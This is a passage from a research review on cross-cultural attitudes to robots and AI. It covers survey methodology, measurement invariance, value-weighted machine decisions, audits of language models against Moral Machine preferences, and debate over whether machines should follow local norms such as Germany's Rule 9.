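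The evidence about collectivism also has problems. The researchers discarded 43% of the throws because participants had made them in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for a real decision. They also don't describe any adjustment for each person making dozens of throws. If they made none, the analysis treats several thousand throws by 115 people as if each came from a different person, which makes a result look much more certain than it is.

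A more basic difficulty with comparing values and nationality is that nationality may matter because of the values it produces. If growing up in China makes people more collectivist, and collectivism makes them include the robot, an analysis with both variables would attribute most of the effect to collectivism and little to nationality. That result would support a cultural explanation of the difference between countries. A fair comparison would report how much nationality and values each predict alone, and how much they predict together.

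Measured values can also leave much of a national difference unexplained, as they did in the survey about people's ideal AI. The rest might come from values nobody measured or from something other than values. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, analyzed nationally representative surveys from 47 countries and found that acceptance of AI is linked to a country's political regime, even after allowing for individualism. Democracy also partly explains why people in emerging economies accept AI more readily. Comparing China with the United States therefore also means comparing two political systems, and measuring collectivism alone won't separate political differences from cultural ones.

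### How a survey can create a national difference

The simplest cause of a false national difference is a difference in who was surveyed. Sindermann, Sha and colleagues introduced a short questionnaire on attitudes to AI, using samples that were 75% women in Germany, 77% in Britain and 35% in China. If women everywhere were 10 percentage points more likely than men to be worried about AI, the share of worried people would be 4 points higher in the German sample than in the Chinese one because of gender alone.

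Researchers can correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but only if those groups include enough people. The German sample in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had 228 people, and only 17 were 50 or older. To match the population, those 17 would have to represent about half of Germany's adults. Setting quotas for age and sex before the survey starts, or drawing people at random from a population register, works better. Neither weighting nor quotas will help with characteristics that researchers haven't measured, such as an unusual interest in technology among people who take surveys for money.

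Even professional surveys can give different results for the same country. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares several international survey programs on political attitudes. In the worst case, two programs placed the same national population 1.04 standard deviations apart, which is more than the gap between Chinese and American ratings of tact. Repeated rounds of one program with the same questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.13 on average. Comparing Japan's figure from one survey with Germany's from another is therefore risky.

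Translation is another source of false differences. Translating the questions back into the original language, as Li and colleagues and Komatsu and colleagues did, catches mistakes, but a phrase can pass this check and still sound stronger in one language. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, used back-translation and expert review to produce a Japanese version of a widely used questionnaire about AI. After testing it on 3,689 people, they still had to drop one statement because answers to it were too weakly related to the rest. Researchers could also randomly assign bilingual people to one version or the other, so that any difference in their answers would be due to the language.

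People in different countries also use rating scales differently. *Clusters of cultures* cites evidence that people in Spain, Italy and Greece are more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content than people in Germany, France and England. According to *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, Americans tend to choose the ends of a scale more often than the Japanese do.

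*Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* describes research in which collectivists tended to favor extreme answers, so researchers can't assume that collectivists avoid them and need to check for response styles in their own data. They can mix statements that favor robots with statements that oppose them, since a person who agrees with both kinds is probably agreeing regardless of content. They can also look at unrelated questionnaires. In *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample*, Chinese participants scored higher than Western ones on some questionnaires and lower on others, so a general habit of agreeing could not explain the results.

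The 29-country survey allows a partial check of this kind. High numbers meant more comfort with the car and the operation, so a habit of agreeing or of choosing high numbers can't explain why Filipinos were the most concerned on all three questions. The results for Japan and South Korea are less certain. Answers from 4 to 6 did not count as uncomfortable, so a habit of choosing the middle would make a country look less uncomfortable than it is. Comparing the share of people who chose 7 to 10 would help show whether the Japanese and South Koreans are more comfortable with these machines.

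### Do the questions measure the same thing?

Many questionnaires combine several statements into one score. Suppose a questionnaire measures how polite people want robots to be, and one of its three statements is that a robot needs to use honorifics with older people. A Korean might rate all three statements 4 out of 5. An American who wants equally polite robots might rate the other two 4 but the honorifics statement only 2.5, because English has few honorifics. The Korean's average would be 4 and the American's 3.5, even though they want the same level of politeness.

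Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way in each group. To test for it, researchers assume that a person's answer to each statement has three parts:

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + error

The weight is how much the answer changes when the attitude becomes one unit stronger. The starting point is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero on the scale. In the example, the honorifics statement has a lower starting point in the United States than in Korea. Researchers then test for three kinds of match, each stricter than the one before.

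| Test | What has to match between countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong together | The general structure of the attitude |
| Metric | The weight of each statement | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The starting point of each statement | The countries' averages |

At each step, researchers force the relevant numbers to be equal in all countries and check how much worse the model then fits the answers. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1. Under a widely used rule, the questionnaire fails if the index drops by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

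If a questionnaire fails the configural test, people in the two countries don't connect the same ideas, and a single score would be misleading in at least one of them. Researchers can drop statements that don't belong or write a new questionnaire with people from both countries. Otherwise, they should describe each country separately.

When only some of the weights differ, researchers can let those vary and keep the others equal. *Psychometric Properties and Measurement Invariance of the Awareness of Age-Related Change* gives an example from a questionnaire about aging. Statements about physical health and mental decline counted for more in Taiwanese people's answers than in Germans'. Once the researchers let the weights of those statements differ, the model fitted about as well as before.

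Claims about countries most often depend on the scalar test, which questionnaires often fail. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military AI in nine countries. The weights matched across countries but the starting points did not, so the paper treats the countries' averages as approximate and concentrates on relationships within each country. *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* had the same result, so it did not compare the two groups' averages at all.

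Sometimes a single statement causes the failure. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* (2026) compared Chinese and international students at a university in China. Forcing the starting points to be equal lowered the fit from 0.954 to 0.943. The drop came mainly from a statement about not finding a satisfactory job after graduation, which doesn't mention AI. When the researchers let its starting point differ between the groups, the fit rose to 0.953. They could then compare the groups using the remaining statements, though they call this basis limited.

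With dozens of countries, there may be too many mismatches to fix one at a time. A method called alignment estimates each country's average while keeping the mismatches as small and few as possible. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applied it to a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions, and some places changed rank. Researchers still disagree about whether a questionnaire must pass these tests before they can compare countries. A difference between two countries may still be real if the questionnaire fails the scalar test, and a large gap may survive any reasonable correction, but small gaps and exact rankings are much less trustworthy.

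*The positive–negative–competence (PNC) model of psychological responses to representations of robots* introduced a questionnaire that passed all three tests for the United Kingdom and the United States, although these two countries share a language and much else. But researchers often skip the tests. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026) found that Germans were more positive about AI than Serbians by 0.78 standard deviations, a large difference, but cautions that invariance was not checked. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, found 51 recent studies that developed or tested questionnaires about attitudes to AI, only four of which covered more than one country. Questionnaires with nearly the same name also measured different things, from general approval to specific worries about nursing or defense.

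According to *The Multidimensionality of Welfare State Attitudes*, these tests need at least three questions about the same attitude. They therefore can't be used on the driverless-car question in the 29-country survey, the question about accepting a cleaning robot, or any one of Li and colleagues' ratings. For these, it would again help to ask about the same job done by a person. If Filipinos were also the least comfortable in taxis with human drivers, some of their discomfort with driverless cars would not be due to the missing driver.

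## How could a system's own decisions be tested against people's norms?

In most surveys about household robots and self-driving cars, people judged actions written by researchers rather than chosen by a machine. A company that wants to know whether its robot behaves acceptably in Shanghai or Chicago needs judgments of what that robot does, which depends on how it makes decisions.

### How a machine weighs values

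To make a value-based decision, a system scores each option on each value and multiplies each score by a weight, which expresses how much that value counts. It then picks the option with the highest total. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, write the total as:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is the situation that an option leads to, and Aᵢ is something that matters about it, such as physical harm. The function uᵢ turns Aᵢ into a score, and wᵢ is that score's weight.

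*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. The table shows how much each meal would raise or lower four of the user's values.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 10 | 10 | −7 | 15 | 28 |
| Toast | 5 | −10 | −1 | 20 | 14 |
| Pizza from a local company | 20 | −3 | −20 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
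| Pizza from a multinational chain | 20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

If all four values count equally, the robot serves the frozen meal. If the user's desires count more than 3.25 times as much as each of the other values, it orders the local pizza. If saving money counts more than about 3.3 times as much, it makes toast.

In the full program, the weights also change over time. Each value has a target, and its importance grows with the square of how far the user is below that target. If health is 50 points below its target and wealth is 20 points below, health counts 6.25 times as much, other things being equal. The robot could therefore serve the same person different dinners on different days.

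The scores matter as much as the weights. Cranefield and colleagues decided that toast lowers health by 10 points, and a designer who chose 2 points would have built a different robot with the same weights. So people can't tell from a robot's weights alone whether it will behave as they want.

Some people think certain values should never be traded for others. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) rank norms and give the higher ones weights so large that a noticeable improvement on one outweighs everything below it. In one of their 98 test problems, a trolley will kill five people. The robot can divert it toward three others or push one person into its path. If avoiding direct personal harm ranks first, that norm gets a weight of 200 and reducing deaths gets a weight of 1, so the robot diverts the trolley. If the ranking is reversed, the robot pushes the person.

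A strict ranking of values is easy to explain, but it makes a robot less sensitive to context. A household robot that ranked safety above privacy would go straight into an occupied bathroom whether there was a fire or just a burst pipe, if doing so made its owner even slightly safer. People in both China and the United States distinguished between these emergencies.

### Where the weights come from

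Designers can ask people which considerations should guide a system's decisions. Gros and colleagues had 100 students and university staff rate how relevant various considerations were to a self-driving car's decisions, from 1 to 5. In life-or-death situations, physical harm averaged 4.61 and damage to the car itself 2.01. In everyday driving, physical harm fell to 3.91 and damage to the car rose to 3.80. Obeying the law was also rated more relevant in everyday driving (3.07 against 2.42). A car that gave these considerations the same weights in both situations would therefore match people's ratings poorly in at least one of them.

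These ratings aren't weights, though, because a person who rates both harm and legality 4 hasn't told the designers how much extra risk would justify breaking a traffic law.

Designers can also have the system learn from people's choices. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a program that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Raters saw pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to give each outcome a score R that predicts these choices:

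probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. During training, these learned scores made up 70% of the program's reward, and basic safety rules made up the other 30%.

Mbrice and colleagues compared the program's decisions with those that would minimize casualties. The decisions matched in 42.5% of the test scenarios after training with human feedback, and in 90.3% without that feedback. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the program accurately learned this preference.

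The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The program trained on feedback never swerved left, although doing so would have minimized casualties in half of the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why a car would avoid one side of the road. The researchers also report that the learned reward leveled off while the actual outcomes kept getting worse, which suggests that the program was learning noise. The feedback came from only two college students, so even perfect training would have taught the program only what those two preferred.

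To find out which values take priority in a program trained this way, researchers have to give it cases and record what it does, because nobody can inspect its values directly.

### Three robots and an outfit

The table compares simple robots using the outfit ratings that Li and colleagues collected in China. It gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of what each robot would do, assuming that the person asking for an opinion is equally likely to be the robot's owner, a friend of the owner or a stranger.

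| Robot | Owner | Friend | Stranger | Average in China | Average in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 4.16 | 4.20 | 5.61 | 4.66 | 5.40 |
| Always tactful | 5.40 | 5.63 | 4.47 | 5.17 | 3.94 |
| Tactful with owner and friend, honest with strangers | 5.40 | 5.63 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 4.43 |

(The American averages assume that the relationship makes no difference, since Li and colleagues found no significant effect of it there.)

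If a robot's only information was that it was in China, it would do best by always being tactful. Its average would be 0.51 points higher than if it were always honest. If it could also recognize strangers, it would gain another 0.38 points.

The best fixed rule also depends on where the robot works. In a hotel lobby where nine out of ten people are strangers, the honest robot would average 5.47 in China and the tactful one 4.57. Honesty becomes the better fixed rule once strangers make up more than about 54% of the people the robot meets.

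These averages hide disagreement. If people's ratings of honesty and tact were unrelated and roughly followed a normal distribution, about 28% of the Chinese participants would have preferred honesty toward the owner, and about 28% would have preferred tact toward strangers. Even the best of the three robots would then go against the wishes of more than a quarter of people in each case.

Averaging can also hide outrage by offsetting it with mild approval. A robot would average 5.5 if half of the participants rated it 5 and half rated it 6. It would also average 5.5 if three quarters rated it 7 and the rest rated it 1, but then many households would want to return it.

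The calculation also adds up ratings from different people. Each participant read about only one relationship, so nobody judged a robot that is kind to its owner's friends and blunt with everyone else. People who approve of each remark separately might find such a robot two-faced. Participants always answered as the robot's owner, so the ratings don't show how much honesty strangers would want from it.

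### An audit of four language models

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether language models acting as robots follow the preferences of the country they are working in. The preferences came from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car should spare.

They turned three of its features into questions about whether to first help many people or few, the young or the old, and people of high or low status. Each question appeared in one task about care, one about education and one about public services. For example, a robot evacuating a hotel can first help either three wheelchair users or one. A companion robot can comfort a child or a grandparent first, and a ticketing robot can first rebook a celebrity or an ordinary traveler.

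GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Each question came with four kinds of prompt, and the models answered every version 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

The researchers compared the models' choices with country scores, not directly with the percentage of people who made each choice. The scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, among 117 countries. On sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japanese users still favored the larger group, so a score of 0 doesn't mean they were indifferent.

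The main measure, Kendall's tau, measures how closely a model's ordering of the countries matches the Moral Machine's. If a model helps the larger group in 90% of its American answers and 70% of its Japanese ones, that pair of countries is in the right order. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal.

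Across all 864 pairs, tau was 0.086, so only about 74 more pairs were in the right order than in the wrong one. Mistral Large did best at 0.315. Gemini scored 0.069, GPT-4o 0.009 and DeepSeek R1 −0.051.

A low tau is not always a failure. People in all four countries favored the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, and differed only in how strongly. A robot that followed the majority in each country would therefore make the same choice everywhere, so its tau would be 0. This matters most for the tasks that involve choosing between many people and few, where the model didn't differentiate between countries in nearly half of the results. In most of those cases, it probably helped the larger group every time. Ng and Kasneci accept that ignoring culture isn't necessarily wrong, but worry that such a robot would always put minorities last.

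They also report that about 31% of results in English and Spanish were well calibrated, against 18% in Chinese and Japanese. To count as well calibrated, a model had to rank the country correctly and choose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. Results for countries with weak preferences are more likely to fail the second condition. On the first condition alone, models ranked the country correctly in 39% of results for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan, so they were not generally better at ranking the Western countries.

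The differences between models and between tasks are more worrying. On the American questions about status, DeepSeek R1 almost always helped the person of lower status, while Gemini helped the person of higher status 90% of the time. In rehabilitation, GPT-4o tended to put a homeless patient ahead of a CEO, but at the ticket desk it tended to put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveler. Two hospitals in the same city could have robots with opposite priorities because they bought different models.

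The researchers wrote only one task for each combination of feature and application, so the cause of the differences between tasks is hard to know. In Chinese, the models usually favored the young in the care task and the old in the service task. The care task involved a child and a grandparent in distress, while the service task involved a young unemployed adult and an older adult with chronic needs. The models may have been responding to need rather than age.

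The larger, younger or higher-status side also always came first, so a habit of picking the first answer could look like a preference. The researchers checked for this by lowering every percentage by 5 or 10 points, which hardly changed the results. But subtracting the same amount from every country's percentage almost always leaves the countries in the same order, so this check proves little. They could have tested for the habit by swapping the order of the options.

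Telling the models which country they were in made no difference overall: tau was 0.051 with or without this information. Also asking them to reason step by step lowered tau to −0.079. Adding examples of each country's tendencies raised it to 0.319, but the examples partly revealed the answer, for instance that people there often prioritize the many. Even with these examples, GPT-4o didn't improve, and results for choices between many people and few got worse.

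All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may do better with such examples, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 usually followed a simulated family's customs once given the rules.

### Moral dilemmas in many languages

Other researchers have tested language models on the original crash dilemmas. Using the MultiTP benchmark, which presents the dilemmas in 107 languages, researchers found weak agreement between most of 19 models and the people of each country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) later used MultiTP to test seven newer models in 20 countries.

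The test measured how far each model's preferences on six features, such as age and number, were from those of people in the country. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an average distance of 0.454. A model that was off by about 19 percentage points on every feature would have the same distance. Giving Phi-4 a paragraph describing the country's values reduced its average distance only to 0.452.

The researchers then had the model answer as four people from the country: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and a typical resident. They based these characters on answers to the World Values Survey. Their program combined the four answers and shifted each decision toward earlier ones for the same country. This reduced Phi-4's distance to 0.346, or about 14 points per preference. All seven models improved, by 3% to 24%.

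Much of this improvement may have had little to do with the country. When the researchers gave two other models characters from the wrong country, the distance grew by at most 0.003 for the smaller model and by about 0.02 for the larger one. Less extreme answers also score better on this measure, so a program can improve its score by making a model's answers more moderate, even if it learns nothing about Vietnam or Brazil.

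Larger models may do better without such help. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement with human preferences improves steadily with size. But the largest model that Dao-Sy and colleagues tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the furthest from human preferences. They ran it in a compressed form, which may have affected its answers.

The language a model reasons in also matters. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had nine models judge everyday conflicts, 847 from an English-language forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The models judged the conflicts in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

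For the forum's stories, changing the language a model reasoned in changed how often it condemned the storyteller by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The models were generally more lenient when both were in Chinese. Their moral priorities stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88 between conditions, so language mainly affected how severely they judged.

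These averages understate the effect of the story's language. For most models, translating the story reversed at least as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, but more of the reversals from translation canceled out. A robot that passed an audit based on averages could still give a Chinese speaker and an English speaker opposite answers about the same family argument.

Models don't necessarily become more like local people when they switch languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the link between moral values and models' judgments varied by language but only partly matched known human cultural patterns.

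### Do crash preferences apply to other robots?

Ng and Kasneci assume that countries keep roughly the same order when the question changes from whom a car should spare to whom a robot should help first. They acknowledge that they couldn't verify this, because no people answered the robot questions.

A country's place in the ranking for car crashes may be a poor guide to its place for tutoring or ticket sales. Gros and colleagues found that people's priorities changed between deadly and everyday situations even when the machine was a car in both. In the survey of four uses of AI in Japan, the United States and Germany, the order of the countries reversed from one use to another.

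The preference for high status is especially doubtful, since Moral Machine users chose equal treatment once they could answer with a slider. A robot at a ticket desk also has options that the website didn't offer, such as serving whoever came first. If most people in Mexico want the robot to do that, a model that puts celebrities first would break a Mexican norm even though it matches Mexico's Moral Machine score.

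The assumption is more plausible for helping the larger group, at least when the danger is serious. Even so, a person may want a car to spare five people instead of one but want a teaching robot to help the one student who is furthest behind.

Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the nine robot tasks to people in the four countries, with equal treatment as an option. The audit shows that the models don't reproduce crash preferences in other settings, but until someone runs this test, it can't show that the models treat people in ways those people would reject.

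### A study that would close the gap

A better study would have people in many countries judge decisions that systems had actually made. Researchers would build four versions of one decision program, identical except for their weights:

- one gives all values equal weight;
- one puts safety and honesty first;
- one puts privacy and people's feelings first;
- one changes its weights with the danger and with the person's relationship to the owner.

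The four versions would control a household robot, a care robot, a self-driving car and an AI agent that runs errands online. Each would face the same two conflicts, between safety and privacy and between honesty and feelings. For instance, the care robot would detect a patient's fall behind a closed door, and the car would detect signs of illness in a passenger who doesn't want anyone told. Participants would watch recordings of what each version did.

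| Factor | What varies | How it is assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 12 countries | By residence |
| Application | Housework, care, driving, online errands | Everyone sees all four |
| Value weights | The four versions | Everyone sees all four, in random order |
| Context | Mild or serious danger, owner or stranger | At random |
| Who acts | The machine, or a person doing the same thing | At random |

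If a person did the same thing in some recordings, researchers could tell whether participants object to the machine or to the action. The honesty cases should also cover more than one type of deception, since the people surveyed by Rosero and colleagues tolerated a kind lie but not secret filming. They also disapproved of a robot that pretended to feel pain and avoided work, according to Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?*

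Before seeing the system's decision, participants would judge whether each option is permissible, including asking a person or treating everyone equally where that is possible. After seeing it, they would rate how much blame the system deserves and how far they would trust it with a similar task. Researchers should analyze these three answers separately.

The study also needs to measure behavior. Participants could choose one version of the errand agent to write to another participant on their behalf, with real money at stake. They could then pay a small part of their earnings to change its message before it is sent. Someone who rates tact highly but pays to make the message more honest would be showing a preference for honesty that their rating did not capture.

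Researchers should choose twelve countries that let them separate the effects of individualism from those of tightness, which is how strictly a society enforces its norms. Three countries would come from each combination of individualist or collectivist and tight or loose. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the United States, for example, each represent a different combination. Twelve is still a small number for estimating how much countries vary in general. Researchers would recruit about 1,000 people in each country, from a population register where possible and otherwise with quotas for age, sex, education and region. They would use two recruitment companies in every country.

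Participants would also answer questions about their own values, and researchers would check that these questions work the same way in every country. They would test the translations on bilingual people and publish their analysis plan before collecting data.

**Analysis.** The statistical model would split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + country + application + context + version + country × version + application × version + context × version + country × application × version + person + person × version + error

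The country part shows only whether people in a country rate every version higher, perhaps because they use the scale differently, so it gives a manufacturer no reason to build a different robot. The important part is country × version, which shows whether people in different countries prefer different weights. Researchers would compare its size with that of person × version, which captures disagreement within a country, and with the parts for application and context.

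This study could measure the difference between two countries' preferences to within about 0.22 points in each application, assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8, about the same as for the household robot, and that ratings of any two versions are unrelated. In the outfit scenario, Americans favored honesty over tact by 1.46 points and Chinese participants favored tact by 0.45, a difference of 1.91 points. The study would easily detect a difference that large, and many much smaller ones.

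### What would count against cultural tailoring

The most useful test would be to choose the best version using the answers of half the participants, then see how the other half rate it. Researchers could first choose one version for the whole world, then let the choice depend on application and context, then on country as well, and finally on each person's answers to a few questions about what they want.

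In the outfit ratings, for example, the best single rule for equal numbers of Chinese and American users is to always be honest, which averages 5.03. Knowing only the relationship doesn't help, because honesty averages higher than tact for strangers, owners and friends, though only barely for owners and friends. Choosing honesty in the United States and tact in China raises the average to 5.28, and making an exception for strangers in China raises it to 5.47. Tailoring by country clearly helps here, but this scenario had one of the largest cultural differences in the survey.

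Cultural tailoring would fail the test if knowing the country added less than 0.1 points after the system had accounted for application and context, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a larger gain. The threshold is a judgment, so the researchers should set it in advance. The case against tailoring would be stronger if a few personal questions added much more than knowing the country did, since a robot can ask its owner those questions on the first day.

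A large gain from using people's country would support tailoring by country only if it appeared with both recruitment companies, and in people's behaviour as well as their ratings. Differences between applications would also matter. If Japanese participants preferred more privacy from a care robot but less from a car, culture would matter, but a single "Japan" setting for every machine would be wrong.

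## Should a system follow local norms?

Suppose a survey found that nearly everyone in some country wants a care robot to keep a serious diagnosis from a patient if the family asks. A manufacturer would then know what people there expect, but not whether the robot should keep the secret, because a majority can be wrong.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that researchers who use the Moral Machine's results as a standard for self-driving cars make the mistake philosophers call deriving an "ought" from an "is". The results describe what visitors to a website chose. Concluding from them what cars ought to do requires a further premise, such as that machines ought to do what most people want, and that premise needs its own defense.

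More detailed data wouldn't remove the difficulty. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives the example of an action that 70% of people judge right and 30% judge wrong. A machine could follow the majority, act in 70% of cases, or leave the decision to a person, and the percentages don't show which it should do. Adding up everyone's preferences and picking the option that satisfies people most may not help either. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the total is still a fact about what people want, and some may want it out of prejudice.

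The researchers who built Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts on everyday acts, tried to avoid the problem by presenting it as only a model of what people believe. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they accept that a prevailing norm can be harmful, as when people in much of the world smoked indoors. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a machine that issues moral judgments can't merely describe what people believe, since calling an act wrong tells people not to do it. Robots and cars are even further from merely describing norms, because they act.

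Under moral relativism, an act is right in a society whenever that society believes it is right. A good survey would then be direct evidence of what a machine there should do. In *The Relativistic Car*, Pölzler (2021) observes that almost everyone who writes about the ethics of self-driving crashes assumes the opposite view, universalism. He thinks universalism is more controversial than they realize and may have undesirable practical results, so he examines a car whose programmers assume that what a society believes is right determines what is right there.

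The surveys can't show that relativism is true, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Relativism also implies that anyone who campaigns against a norm her whole society accepts is mistaken until her society comes to agree with her. And a relativist would still have to decide whether a few clicks on a website count as a society's moral beliefs.

Surveys can still inform the decision. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021) proposes that philosophers supply questions and hypotheses, researchers put them to the public, and philosophers use the answers in their work. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) likewise rejects using surveys alone to decide how to program cars, but thinks lawmakers would be foolish to ignore a clear and well-measured tendency in public opinion.

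### Four positions

There are reasons to follow local norms even if relativism is false. A machine that works among people who had no say in its rules has a kind of power over them, and following their norms is one way to make that power legitimate. Awad and colleagues also warn that if citizens reject the ethicists' solution, they will refuse the cars, and the solution will help nobody. If self-driving cars crash less than human drivers, a slightly worse rule that people accept could save more lives than an ideal rule that keeps the cars off the road. For many norms, local practice also determines what is correct, as when a car should keep left in Japan because everyone else there does.

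Others would hold machines to the same limits everywhere. A right protects a person against what other people want, so it would give little protection if public opinion could override it. If a woman of 75 is entitled to the same protection as a younger person in Munich, it's hard to see why she should lose it by flying somewhere with different opinions. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, reasoned from human dignity in this way. It applied the same reasoning to care robots, which may lay out a patient's medicine but must not force the patient to take it. Shared limits still allow for local manners, such as a robot bowing in Seoul but not in Chicago.

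A third position is to adapt to the individual user. Most disagreement about machines is between people in the same country, so a robot will usually learn more by asking its owner than by looking up its location. Adapting to the user also respects people's right to run their own lives. The commission itself gives the supporting example of a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either go over the cliff or risk hitting them. If a programmer has already decided what the car will do, the driver has lost a choice that was theirs to make. A car that carried out its occupant's decision would restore some of that choice.

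The fourth position is the theory of appropriateness, which Leibo and colleagues set out in 2024. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues develop it further in *Societal and technological progress* (2025). They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on a single ethics. They treat disagreement as permanent and think societies hold together through courts, legislatures, manners and habits of compromise. They conclude that designers should ask "How can we live together?" instead of looking for values that everyone secretly shares.

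Following local norms differs from following national norms because the relevant group may be an office, a congregation or an online forum. The 2025 essay proposes four design principles. First, systems need much more information about their situation. Second, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use. Third, systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Fourth, authority over systems should be divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

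The best argument for the theory is about how people learn morals. According to Leibo and colleagues, people can't tell which of their own norms other cultures share, because breaking an arbitrary rule brings the same disapproval as breaking an essential one. Anyone who tries to write neutral principles for all machines will therefore tend to include parts of their own culture. The researchers deny that this makes every norm acceptable. They argue that living together depends on fair procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, though they defend these as working agreements rather than timeless truths.

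### A child, a pensioner and Rule 9

Rule 9 of the German commission strictly prohibits any distinction by "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" when a car can't avoid a crash. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule. Moral Machine users, by contrast, spared the younger side in about three quarters of their choices about age.

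The commission recorded a disagreement about how many people a car should save, but none about age. It drew on a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. But it also compared a car to a compulsory vaccine, which lowers everyone's risk but may harm a few people, without anyone knowing beforehand who they will be. A program that minimizes the number of victims could be acceptable for the same reason, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

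This argument works for the number of people but not for their age. Suppose a car must hit either five people or one, and nobody knows in advance which of the six they will be. If the car chooses at random, each person has a one in two chance of dying. If it always spares the larger group, everyone's chance falls to one in six. Now suppose it must hit either a child or a pensioner. A rule that spares the child lowers the child's chance of dying from one half to zero and raises the pensioner's from one half to one, and both know beforehand which of them it will spare.

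A defender of the rule could reply that everyone is young at some point, so each person would benefit from the rule early in life and be disadvantaged by it later. People born after the rule takes effect may accept that argument, but the rule would only disadvantage someone who is already 75.

Germany wrote part of Rule 9 into law in 2021. The act requires cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives no weight to personal characteristics when danger to human life is unavoidable. Kirchmair notes that the act leaves out the rule's ban on offsetting victims against one another and doesn't require cars to save the greater number. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge add in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) that the act never defines "personal characteristics", so it's unclear whether a car may consider that a pedestrian is jaywalking.

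Following local norms seems to mean that cars should spare the child nearly everywhere, because countries differed mainly in how strongly they favored the young. Older people would then be more likely to die because of their age. But favoring the young may not be the local norm. When given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment, which Rule 9 demands, while Moral Machine users leaned toward the young even on the sliders. A government that wants to follow public opinion therefore first has to decide which question to measure it with.

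If the same limits apply everywhere, no car may consider age. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child it could have spared, and they think any government that adopts such a rule will have trouble explaining it. Supporters of this position also have to say which limits are universal, which is hard because every list of rights was drawn up in a particular place, even if the rights themselves may be universal. Most German legal scholars think human dignity rules out offsetting lives, but Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't prohibit programming a car to save the greater number.

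If cars adapted to their users, one owner could choose to protect children and another could choose equal treatment. The pensioner on the crosswalk agreed to neither, but whether she lived would depend on whose car it was. Kirchmair argues that companies and private individuals have no right to make such decisions for others. After a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, Germany responded with a 2022 decree forbidding cars to prioritize their occupants' protection over other people's. A personal setting is easier to defend for someone who rides alone and would rather go over the cliff than hit a child, because they risk only their own life.

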